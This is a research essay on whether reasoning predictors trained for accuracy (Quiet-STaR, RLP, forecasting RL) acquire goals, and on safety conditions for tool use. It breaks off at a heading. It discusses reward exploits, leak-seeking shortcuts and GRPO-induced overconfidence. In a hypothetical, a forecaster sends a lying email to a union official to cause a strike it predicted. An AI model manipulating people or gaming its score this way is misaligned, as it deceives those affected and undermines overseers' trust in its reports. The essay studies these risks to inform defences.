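None of these experiments directly tests whether a system is pursuing a goal. One common definition, by MacDermott and colleagues, is that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps to predict what it does.

Suppose a mouse in a maze faces ten forks and turns towards the cheese at nine of them. If we predict its turns by assuming that it moves at random, we give each turn a probability of 50%, and our average log loss is 0.69. If we assume instead that it wants the cheese and turns towards it 90% of the time, the loss falls to 0.33. The improvement roughly measures how strongly the mouse pursues cheese.

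A system could pursue a goal but score low because it lacks skill, or behave well while its internal aims were different. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both behaviour and internal representations. In the study, GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time towards a goal in mazes that it could see in full. There were ten mazes for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and the model attempted each maze ten times, for 3,000 attempts in all.

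The model chose the best possible move less often as the mazes grew larger and denser. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. This is planning through an intermediate step, with moves that change a simulated world. But the goal came from the prompt, and OpenAI had trained the model well beyond prediction. The result shows that such a model can pursue a goal it is given, but does not establish whether training on prediction produces goals.

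The key was useless once the door was removed, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read information from the model's hidden states. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The states held more of the map and the longer plan before the model reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. Perhaps the written reasoning contained the rest of the plan by then. Someone who looked only at the later states would see less planning than had taken place.

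### If nobody can measure goals objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measurement can be objective. Some of its objections are technical. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a wandering mouse can count as a perfect cheese-seeker. So can a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. Careful definitions may handle such cases, for instance by requiring researchers to first measure what a system can do.

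A deeper problem is that the same behavior fits goals described at different levels of detail. If the only cheese in the maze is a piece of cheddar, "it wants cheese", "it wants cheddar" and "it wants to stop being hungry" all predict the same moves. New situations can separate any two of these, but other descriptions will always fit everything seen so far. The useless key in Arghal's mazes raises this problem in a real experiment. The researchers count a detour to the key as an error in pursuing the goal square, but someone else could describe the same moves as successfully pursuing the square and, sometimes, a key.

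The problem is harder when there are other agents. If two mice are competing for cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse believes about the second. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so researchers have to simplify it, and their simplifications affect the answer.

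Measuring goal-directedness from a system's internal states still requires a choice about what counts as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that trains a classifier on the internal states of two kinds of network, those rewarded rarely and those rewarded often, and treats the first kind as goal-directed. The classifier then sorts new systems by which kind they resemble, so the result depends on the assumption that rare rewards produce goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

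The argument about granularity seems right, but it matters less to the dispute over predictors than one might expect, because people can check the following claims without agreeing on what a goal is. LawZero's theorem defines a dangerous Predictor by how much its answers raise the odds of a named harm, so applying the definition doesn't require deciding what goals the Predictor has. Langosco's view implies that a capable system will take a useful option outside its own computation when it first meets one, and researchers can offer such an option in a sealed test. The claim that goals belong to predicted characters implies that a bias should change when the voice in the prompt changes.

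Researchers can also test whether a system's answers depend on the effects those answers would have. For example, they could ask a predictor for next year's rainfall in Montreal and, in half the trials, tell it that a high forecast will lead its owners to buy it more computers. The forecast can't influence the rain, and the evidence about the weather is the same in every trial. If the forecasts are higher when the predictor is told about the computers, something in the system is responding to the effects of its answers.

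The safety case is weakened in its claim that a predictor has *no* aims. On Rajcic and Søgaard's account, this would mean that describing the system as pursuing some outcome never predicts its answers better than describing it as reporting the evidence. Researchers cannot test every possible outcome. A predictor that passes the rainfall test has shown no sign of an aim involving computers in that setting, but researchers still have to think of other aims to test for.

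## How chains of thought are trained when only the prediction is scored

Training text contains few recorded thoughts, so since 2024 several teams have had models generate their own. The model writes thoughts about a passage and is then measured on how well it predicts the rest, and training reinforces the thoughts that helped. These are probably the closest existing systems to a predictor that reasons at length and is scored only on accuracy during training.

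### Quiet-STaR

An earlier method called STaR had a model write out its reasoning on exam-style questions, then trained it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, extended the idea to arbitrary web pages. Their training works like this:

1. After every token of a passage, the model generates several short thoughts.
2. It predicts what comes next both with and without each thought, and a small extra network decides how to mix the two predictions.
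3. The training program looks up the true next few tokens. Each thought earns the logarithm of the probability that these tokens received, minus the logarithm of the average probability across all the thoughts generated at that point.
4. The program makes the better-than-average thoughts more likely.

If one thought leads to a probability of 50% for the true tokens and another leads to 10%, the average is 30%, and the better thought gets a reward of ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. In one published example, a page about magnesium nitride breaks off after "can be". In its thought, the model starts to write out the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen, which makes the true continuation, "formed by heating the metal", easier to predict.

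Zelikman and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 5.9% to 10.9%, and its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. They did not train it on either test. Training on general web text instead raised the scores less, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

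Thoughts improved prediction mainly at difficult points, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof, and hardly helped at most tokens. The method uses a lot of computation because the model generates a whole thought at every token, including the many where thinking is useless. Zelikman and colleagues warned that nothing in the method prevents harmful or biased reasoning if it helps prediction.

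### Reinforcement Pre-Training

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons before predicting a token, then commits to a single guess. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each point, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the others.

The experiment started with a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already taught to reason, and trained it on 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with 256 contexts per step and several chains of thought per context, and produced at least two million chains in total.

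Before training, reasoning made the model's predictions far worse. On the easiest of three groups of tokens, its accuracy was 41.6% without reasoning and 3.3% with it. Training raised its accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. On the hardest group, accuracy was 20.4% without reasoning before training and 23.8% with reasoning afterwards. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, also rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

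This reward is not a proper scoring rule, even though the model cannot change the text. Suppose the next word in passages of a certain kind is "steps" 60% of the time and "examples" 40% of the time. A model that always guesses "steps" earns 0.6 on average. A model that guesses each word as often as it occurs earns 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Training therefore favours the single best guess and does not reward the model for tracking how uncertain that guess is, so the premise that honesty is optimal fails here.

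Dong and colleagues chose exact matching because they think Quiet-STaR's reward can be exploited by a thought that simply repeats the token it is supposed to help predict. The model can't see that token, so it has to guess, and a logarithmic score should penalize wrong guesses heavily. But Zelikman and colleagues had left out negative rewards to keep training stable, which they acknowledged might introduce some bias. Thoughts containing a correct guess were therefore rewarded, with no penalty for wrong ones.

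### RLP

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought for the information it adds about the next token:

reward = log p(token | text, thought) − log p̄(token | text)

The first probability comes from the model after it has generated the thought. The second comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. After each training step, each of the copy's weights moves 0.1% of the way toward its value in the current model.

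For example, a passage might read "The metal melts at 1,085 °C, so it must be", followed by "copper". If the copy gives "copper" a probability of 0.2 and a thought raises this to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). For each group of thoughts about the same token, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward and applies a small correction for the size of the group.

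| Thought | Probability of "copper" | Reward | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the melting points of common metals | 0.5 | 0.92 | +0.92 |
| Rules out iron, which melts at a higher temperature | 0.4 | 0.69 | +0.62 |
| Repeats the sentence | 0.2 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Suggests silver | 0.1 | −0.69 | −1.23 |

Training makes the first two thoughts more likely and the last two less likely. The real experiments used 16 thoughts per token, each up to 2,048 tokens long.

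The model gains nothing by making the copy worse. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' formulas, the copy's prediction is the same for every thought in a group, so it cancels when the program subtracts the average. If the copy had given "copper" 0.1 instead of 0.2, every reward in the table would be 0.69 higher and the last column would be unchanged. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the copy can deteriorate only if the model does so first, and that lowers the reward. This reason is incomplete, because a model could get worse at predicting without thoughts and stay good at predicting with them.

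Unlike the match reward, this reward has its highest average over many passages when the thoughts bring the model's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the true frequencies.

The table below gives average scores on a set of maths and science tests, before and after the same further training in reasoning.

| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 30.3% | 39.3% |
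| Qwen3-1.7B, more ordinary prediction training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, original | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

Scores keep rising with further training, but RLP's lead at 12 billion parameters shrinks from 18.5 points to 2.8, so ordinary reasoning training supplies most of the same benefit. Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains as compounding with further training. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RLP raised the average score from 60.7% to 65.0%.

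RLP needs little text but a lot of computing. The team scored only one randomly chosen token per document and ran the training on 32 H100 chips. They estimate that RLP on 170 million tokens takes as much computing as ordinary training on 6 billion, because the model has to generate so many thoughts. With equal computing, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4% with RLP and 38.0% with ordinary training. When the number of scored tokens was matched, RLP reached 42.9% and the older Reinforcement Pre-Training method reached 35.7%.

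Later work has changed what gets scored and where the reasoning happens. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards based on the probability of a known answer with rewards based on the logarithm of that probability. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), the model reasons and then writes a whole continuation, and a second model judges whether it matches the original closely enough. This lets training reward a correct paraphrase, but it can also reward a thought that leads to text the judge wrongly accepts.

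*LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pre-training to looped language models, which run the same layers several times. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages until it can predict without writing any thoughts. That saves time but removes the text people could have read.

### Forecasting real events

Other teams have trained reasoning models to forecast news events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with headlines from before each forecast date. The model reasoned and then gave a probability. Its penalty was the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The penalty for a 70% forecast is 0.09 if the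 event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The best version also trained on 100,000 questions a language model had generated from sources such as news articles, and it combined seven forecasts per question. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
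| The model before forecasting training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger reasoning model from 2024, but not the market. Training took about three days on eight H100 chips.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on forecasting questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. Language models wrote the roughly 52,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters. Its calibration also improved on science and general-knowledge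 tests unrelated to forecasting.

The approach is becoming routine. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) applied it to models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* provides a ready-made recipe for training a 27-billion-parameter model on only 1,024 questions.

### How training can undo a proper scoring rule

In one of Turtel and colleagues' runs, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one chain of thought, the model described an outcome as improbable and then gave it a probability of zero. The Brier score should discourage such overconfidence, but the update rule caused it. The rule was GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and divides their differences in reward by the spread of the rewards.

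A small example shows why that division matters. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The penalties are:

- **If the event happens,** 0.01 for the cautious forecast and 0 for the certain one.
- **If it doesn't,** 0.81 for the cautious forecast and 1 for the certain one.

The average penalty is 0.09 for the cautious forecast and 0.10 for the certain one, so the scoring rule favors honesty. But after the program subtracts the average and divides by the spread, the better of the two forecasts always gets +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between them. The certain forecast is better 90% of the time, so its average reward is +0.8 and the update favors exaggeration.

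Turtel and colleagues removed the division, and the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. But some chains of thought then switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. The Brier score doesn't measure whether a chain of thought is readable, so the team added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations, and a possible bonus for a good explanation. These changes helped, but they meant the reward no longer depended on the forecast alone.

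Chandak and colleagues ran into a different problem. A model trained on their score answered "Unknown" with zero confidence in about 40% of its samples. The score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it honestly states 10% confidence, it averages 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0, which is almost as good and takes no effort. Adding one point for a correct answer reduced these responses to about 4% of samples. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honest confidence still gets the highest average score.

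These repairs worked, but they complicate the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is lowest for the honest predictor. The objective in the GRPO case met that standard, but training still produced dishonest predictions, so developers have to check the update rule as well as the score. Worse calibration seems to be a common result. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that reinforcement learning under a proper scoring rule makes calibration worse in practice, though their modified training reached the calibration of a prediction market.

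The choice of rule also affects how precisely a model learns to predict rare events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five rules that all favour honesty but are most sensitive at different probabilities. Log loss responds more than some of the others to errors at low probabilities. Under log loss, mistaking a 2% risk for 0.5% adds about a twelfth as much to the average penalty as mistaking 70% for 90%. Under the Brier score, it adds about 1/180 as much (0.000225 against 0.04). A guardrail that has to estimate small chances of serious harm would therefore get very little training from the Brier score, which most of these forecasting projects use.

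### What the rewards select

In RLP, a thought cannot increase its reward by changing the world, because the next token was in the dataset before training began. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs, where the thought and the next token are statistically independent given the text so far. This training appears to satisfy the plain-language version of LawZero's rule, since it doesn't reward any effect of a released answer. The same is true of training forecasting models on stored news and on events whose outcomes are already known.

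*FutureWorld* (2026) is a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day on events that haven't happened yet. It stores the model's reasoning and rewards it once the outcome is known. The outcome is still open while the model is thinking, so the forecast could affect it if anybody acted on the forecast in the meantime.

Even with fixed data, training selects thoughts for their effect on a score. Ordinary prediction training arguably does much the same. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual log loss is mathematically equivalent to a one-step reinforcement learning problem. The model guesses a token and receives a reward of 1/p if the guess is right, where p is the probability it gave that token, and nothing if it is wrong. So a reward can't by itself be what makes a predictor dangerous.

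Adding thoughts changes how training assigns credit. RLP uses no ordinary prediction loss. It updates the network only by reinforcing whole thoughts that scored well, including parts that didn't contribute to the success. It therefore lacks the protection that ordinary prediction training has against rewarding a disturbance of the hardware.

None of the reported exploits went that far, but they show that models learn whatever shortcuts the score fails to exclude. In the clearest case, more than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer somewhere in their own wording. A model trained on questions with these leaks left in got worse at real forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints instead of weighing evidence. Looking for hints in a question is harmless, but it is a habit of getting the answer by any available route, and what that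 habit leads to depends on what else the model can search.

The evidence on whether thoughts stay readable is mixed. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 of their model's thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant. In one, about a newspaper article on a school competition, the model predicted that the next sentence would probably be about what the winning classes receive. Turtel and colleagues' model began to write in fragments after longer training on noisier data. In both cases the readable style came from earlier training, and the prediction reward did not maintain it. A penalty for straying from the original model would help preserve its style, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried one and dropped it because average accuracy fell from 42.2% to about 41.4%.

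### Maximising and sampling in proportion

All of these methods push the model towards the thoughts that score best. The GFlowNets that Bengio's group suggested for its own system would instead sample each thought in proportion to how well it explains the data. Suppose three thoughts start out equally likely and assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the true text. A trained GFlowNet would sample them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Training that maximised the reward would keep shifting weight to the best thought until the model hardly used the others.

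*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast this shift can be. The researchers trained small networks to tell whether a string of 50 signs contains an odd or even number of minus signs. A quarter of the training examples worked through the string step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. The networks learned the step-by-step method easily but could only guess when they answered immediately.

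With ordinary prediction training, the networks copied the mixture, working step by step in 25% of their answers. They were right 62.5% of the time, counting lucky guesses. When the researchers switched to rewarding correct answers, accuracy quickly rose to 100% and nearly all the answers became long. If each round of training keeps only the correct answers, the odds of a worked answer double every round, because a worked answer is always right and a guess is right half the time. The share of worked answers therefore rises from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%.

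That is the desired result in this task, but the same arithmetic applies to any trait of a chain of thought that correlates with success, including traits nobody chose. If thoughts with some trait succeed 52% of the time and the others 50%, the odds of the trait grow by 4% per round, and after 100 rounds they are about 50 times higher. So if a manipulative or reckless style of thinking helped prediction a little, maximising would eventually make it the model's normal style. Proportional sampling would give that style only a slightly larger share, which would not keep growing, so it would remain one style among many.

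Proportional sampling offers less protection when one thought is used to predict a long passage. If a thought makes each of the next 50 tokens 1.25 times as likely, it makes the whole passage about 70,000 times as likely. A proportional sampler would then use that thought almost exclusively, just as a maximiser would. The two differ most when the evidence is weak, which is also when a predictor most needs to keep considering several explanations.

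The methods also differ in whether they penalize disagreement between thoughts. Suppose half of a model's thoughts lead it to give the true token a probability of 90%, and the other half 10%. RLP scores each thought separately, for an average log loss of 1.20. If the model averaged its predictions before scoring, it would give the token 50%, for a loss of 0.69. RLP therefore discourages chains of thought that commit to one confident story, such as that of an analyst with shares to sell. LawZero's Predictor averages over many samples from the Explainer, so it can consider conflicting stories without this penalty.

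### No tests for goals

None of the papers on these methods reports a test for goal-directed behaviour. They measure accuracy, calibration, prediction loss and, in a few cases, the style of the thoughts. Better scores on maths problems are compatible with all three views.

The forecasting models would be poor subjects for such a test. Turtel's and Chandak's teams both began with models that developers had already trained to reason, so any goals they found might have come from that earlier training. The RLP study has more suitable models: an original Qwen3-1.7B base model, a version with more ordinary prediction training, and a version trained with RLP on the same text. Researchers could give all three the rainfall test. If only the RLP version forecast more rain when a high forecast would bring it more computers, that would be evidence that training thoughts for accuracy produces aims beyond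 answering the question. A fourth version, trained to sample its thoughts in proportion, would help to show whether the thinking or the maximising was responsible. Such a small model might be too weak to connect the forecast with the computers, so researchers could learn little about larger models from an unchanged forecast.

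## Retrieval, tool use and self-review inside a predictor

In RLP and similar methods, a thought can affect only the text that follows it. Practical forecasting systems also look things up, run programs and check their own drafts. Retrieval lets the system select its own evidence, tool calls can change things outside the system, and self-review adds a second evaluator.

Suppose a predictor is asked whether workers at a car factory will strike before the end of June. It can read newspaper archives, run code that counts how often past disputes ended in strikes, or email a union official. Reading the archives doesn't change them, but the official's reply depends on how the email is worded, and the email may also change what the union does.

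### What search adds

Search usually improves forecasts. *Hindcast* (2026) tests nine language models on old prediction-market questions, with and without access to an archive. The archive improved the Brier scores of eight models and worsened the score of one small model. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179. A larger archive helped only a little. Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with a quarter of the archive and 63.4% with all of it.

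How a system searches also matters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents choose their own queries and adapt them to what they find. The system matched human superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the standard ForecastBench benchmark, but did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 harder questions. *FutureSim* (2026) replays the news day by day. In that test, GPT-5.5 had a very negative Brier skill score when limited to one search query, meaning that it did much worse than a simple reference forecast. Asking each question one day before the outcome made the model right far more often, but its skill score did not improve because it spread its probabilities badly.

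A predictor that reasons ideally can't expect to steer its own forecast by choosing its searches. If a strike looks 50% likely, and an article is equally likely to raise that to 80% or lower it to 20%, the average forecast after reading is still 50%. The same holds for any search, as long as the predictor also accounts for searches that find nothing.

A real network that searches for "union strike plans" will find strike plans, and it may fail to account for the fact that its own query selected them. Bengio and colleagues represent the selection of each training record with a separate variable, and they assume that nobody has curated the data to steer the posterior. But when the system retrieves documents for a new question, its search component curates the data. The label on a retrieved article should therefore include the query that found it, as well as the author and date.

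### Answers from after the forecast date

Developers usually test and train forecasters on past questions, because new ones can take months to resolve. They then have to keep the forecaster from seeing anything written after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that date filters aren't enough to prevent later information from leaking in. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although people only began to associate that date with politics in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Such pages may really be old, but a present-day search engine ranks them using more recent data.

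The choice of questions can leak answers too. Suppose somebody in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could already know the answer only if it was no. A forecaster that knows the date of the test can work this out.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used Google's date filter to fetch about 100 pages for each of 393 past questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. One page, a missile database first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023. Another, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025, mentioned no war, which suggested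 the answer to a question about war.

They then had an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with clean documents and 0.108 with documents that contained major hints or the answer itself. The clean documents hardly helped, which fits poorly with the gains in *Hindcast*, but the sample was small and the researchers had chosen the questions because the search results leaked the answers.

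Even a partial leak distorts a score a great deal. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which a model remembers outcomes from its training data. If the leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, it removes a share w(2 − w) of the Brier penalty. For example, if an event happens, a forecast of 60% made without a leak has a penalty of 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty raises it to 80% and cuts the penalty by three quarters, to 0.04. The same arithmetic applies when the leak comes from a web page.

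Stricter filters help. *OracleProto* (2026) found facts from after the cutoff in 1.37% of 10,000 filtered search results, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a rate of about 1.5%. If a system read 100 results per question and leaks occurred independently at the lower rate, about 75% of questions would still have at least one leak, though many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to the answer. Frozen archives can block later pages more reliably, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that researchers still need to check whether results from such archives agree with live performance.

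Leaks are a nuisance in testing, and in training they could also teach the model to look for places where somebody has already written down the answer. In El Lahib's experiment, clean documents improved the Brier score by 0.002 and those with major leaks by 0.136. Training on backtests like these would reward queries that find leaks far more than queries that find legitimate evidence. No page contains the answer to a real question about the future, but there may be a person who decides the outcome, and a system with email can write to that person.

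### Conditions on a tool call

In an appendix to their safety argument, Bengio and colleagues allow tool use on three conditions:

- **Present question.** The call must reduce the Predictor's error on the question it is answering.
- **Evidence only.** The result must enter the Predictor purely as information to condition on, labelled in the same way as the training data.
- **No training to steer.** The calls must not train the Predictor to steer the world. If a learned component selects the calls, it should count a call as successful when it improves the training objective J, whatever else the call achieves.

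Running code on a sealed machine easily meets all three conditions. Using code to count past strikes, for example, adds no new facts and only brings the Predictor closer to what its data already imply. Searching archives also meets the conditions if developers train on old disputes, because no search can change how a dispute in 2019 ended. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides such a setting for training and testing, with date-restricted search and Python.

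The email is harder to judge. Suppose a strike is 50% likely, and the official's reply to a plain question would correctly indicate the outcome 80% of the time. Asking the question would then lower the expected log loss from 0.69 to 0.50. But the system could also write an email falsely telling the official that management plans to close the factory. If this made a strike 95% likely, the system could forecast 95% and lower its expected loss to 0.20, so the lie would be better than the question by the first condition alone.

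That condition is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues refer to "approximation error", which elsewhere in the paper means the gap between the Predictor and the posterior. Code narrows this gap, but a reply from the official adds evidence and so changes the posterior itself. For the condition to allow new evidence, "error" has to mean something closer to distance from the truth, which a system can reduce by changing the facts to match its prediction.

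Under the evidence-only condition, the record would include the email's wording and the fact that an official wrote back that no strike was planned. The Predictor could then discount the reply if the email asked a leading question.

The Predictor would also have to avoid treating its own email as evidence about the strike. For example, journalists in the archives who wrote "Can you confirm that the strike is off?" might usually have already heard that it was, so that a strike followed only 10% of the time. A Predictor that read its own email this way would lower its forecast from 50% to 10% before anybody had replied. Bengio and colleagues prevent this mistake for released predictions by treating them as interventions, which can change beliefs about the future but not about the past. Tool calls need the same treatment, although none of this limits how the email affects the official.

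The third condition stops training from rewarding the lie. It also makes training the system to use email very hard, because developers can't replay an email exchange. The official in the 2019 dispute, for example, will not answer a new message. Developers would have to send real emails and score the forecasts later, and the system would then learn from the results of its own actions. Bengio and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover training the Predictor this way, through on-policy interaction with downstream feedback. Such training brings back the selection for consequences that their design is supposed to exclude.

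They suggest learning from records of past tool use instead. The Predictor could read other people's emails and the replies, and learn to predict what reply a message would get. It would presumably also learn that rumours of a closure cause strikes. Training would not have rewarded it for causing a strike, but whatever chooses the emails could use that knowledge. The three conditions therefore keep training from teaching the Predictor to manipulate people, but a deployed system needs another safeguard against sending manipulative emails.

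### Manipulation as a side effect

Byrnes, who in 2019 had hoped for a predictor with no concept of itself, described how a self-supervised learner, which learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, could become manipulative without being rewarded for it. In an interactive setting, the learner's outputs affect what it sees next. Because it looks for patterns in everything, it also learns what tends to follow its own outputs. It may then start to evaluate an output partly by what would follow.

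For example, the strike forecaster might write down the likely cause of the dispute, after which the scaffold fetches articles about that cause. Given the evidence, the probability is 60% that the cause is asbestos and 40% that it is pay. Suppose the system also weights each cause by how plausible the fetched text looks. It gives the pay articles 0.8 because they are familiar, and the asbestos reports 0.2 because they are full of strange technical detail. The weights become 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for asbestos and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for pay, so the probability of asbestos falls from 60% to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%.

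This reasoning is mistaken because the reports are certain to arrive once the system writes "asbestos", so their strangeness is not evidence against asbestos as the cause. Even so, the system has chosen an output partly for its effect on what comes next.

Two years after the 2019 proposal, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes had come to see this as one more imperfect heuristic that would probably appear early in training and fade as the learner got better at checking itself. That seems right when the data contain the correct answer, since training penalises a system for underrating asbestos whenever asbestos was the cause. The correction is weaker when nobody scores the notes. The forecaster would fetch articles about pay and find plenty of evidence of a pay dispute, but nothing to make it reconsider.

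The essay also describes how data can make a learner's expectations drift. People secretly watch the learner's expectations about share prices. They buy when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall. Expected rises then tend to come true more often than expected falls, so the learner gradually stops expecting falls. One of Byrnes's remedies is to tell the learner what people saw and did, so that it can learn the real cause of the rises. For a predictor with tools, this would mean including its own past queries and messages in its evidence.

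By Byrnes's test, an inner step is worrying if the system takes it because of effects outside the computation. A harmless step would happen for the same reasons if the computer were in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Thoughts and code run in a sealed environment can be harmless by this test. A live search or an email can't, because its purpose is to bring something back from outside.

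Byrnes also relies on the argument that a network without real-world planning would be simpler than a deceptive planner and just as accurate. This argument is much weaker once the learner can send email, because planning whom to ask and how to phrase the question then improves its forecasts.

### A second judge

Alur and colleagues found that individual forecasts were unstable, so their system makes several for each question and combines them. Taking a plain average was substantially more accurate than having a language model read all the drafts, weigh their merits and give a final probability. In its reasoning traces, the reviewing model gave too much weight to outliers.

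Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of a strike and three draft forecasts are 20%, 25% and 70%. Their average is 38%, which adds only 0.007 to the expected Brier score. A reviewer that gives too much weight to the third draft might choose 60%, which adds 0.09. Unlike a reviewer's forecast, the average forecast can never have a worse Brier score than the drafts do on average.

A different kind of review beat the plain average. In the final system, a supervisor looks for points on which the drafts disagree and searches for facts that would settle them, such as a base rate or whether a disputed claim is true. This probably worked better because the supervisor brings in new evidence, but its task also differs from that of the reviewer that only weighed the drafts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

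Review can also make answers consistent without making them accurate. If a system gives a 70% probability to a strike and 50% to no strike, at least one must be wrong because they add up to more than 100%. The system could change them to 60% and 40%, or to 90% and 10%. Both pairs are consistent, and choosing between them requires evidence about strikes.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that keeps a summary of its beliefs, which the language model revises as it searches. The researchers also tried explicit Bayesian updating, in which the model estimated how likely the evidence would be under each outcome and a formula computed the updated probabilities. The forecasts made this way were less accurate. A correct formula doesn't help much if the model's estimates of the likelihoods are poor. LawZero's Predictor also combines its own probabilities by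 formula, so its reasoning will only be as good as those probabilities, which training has to tie to the data.

Calibration can improve without any review. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for instance by giving 60% where 85% would be right, and they suspect that training on human ratings causes this. They correct the hedging with a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. The formula's only input is the probability, so a persuasive draft can't influence the correction as it might sway a reviewer.

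A model that reviews its own answer may repeat the mistake that produced it. El Lahib and colleagues used one model both to grade web pages for leaks and to forecast from them, and they warn that it could misread a page the same way in both tasks. LawZero's guardrail has this weakness, because the Predictor that produces an answer also estimates the harm of releasing it. If it wrongly predicts that union officials will ignore rumours, it will also underestimate the danger of an email that spreads one.

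### Agency in the scaffold

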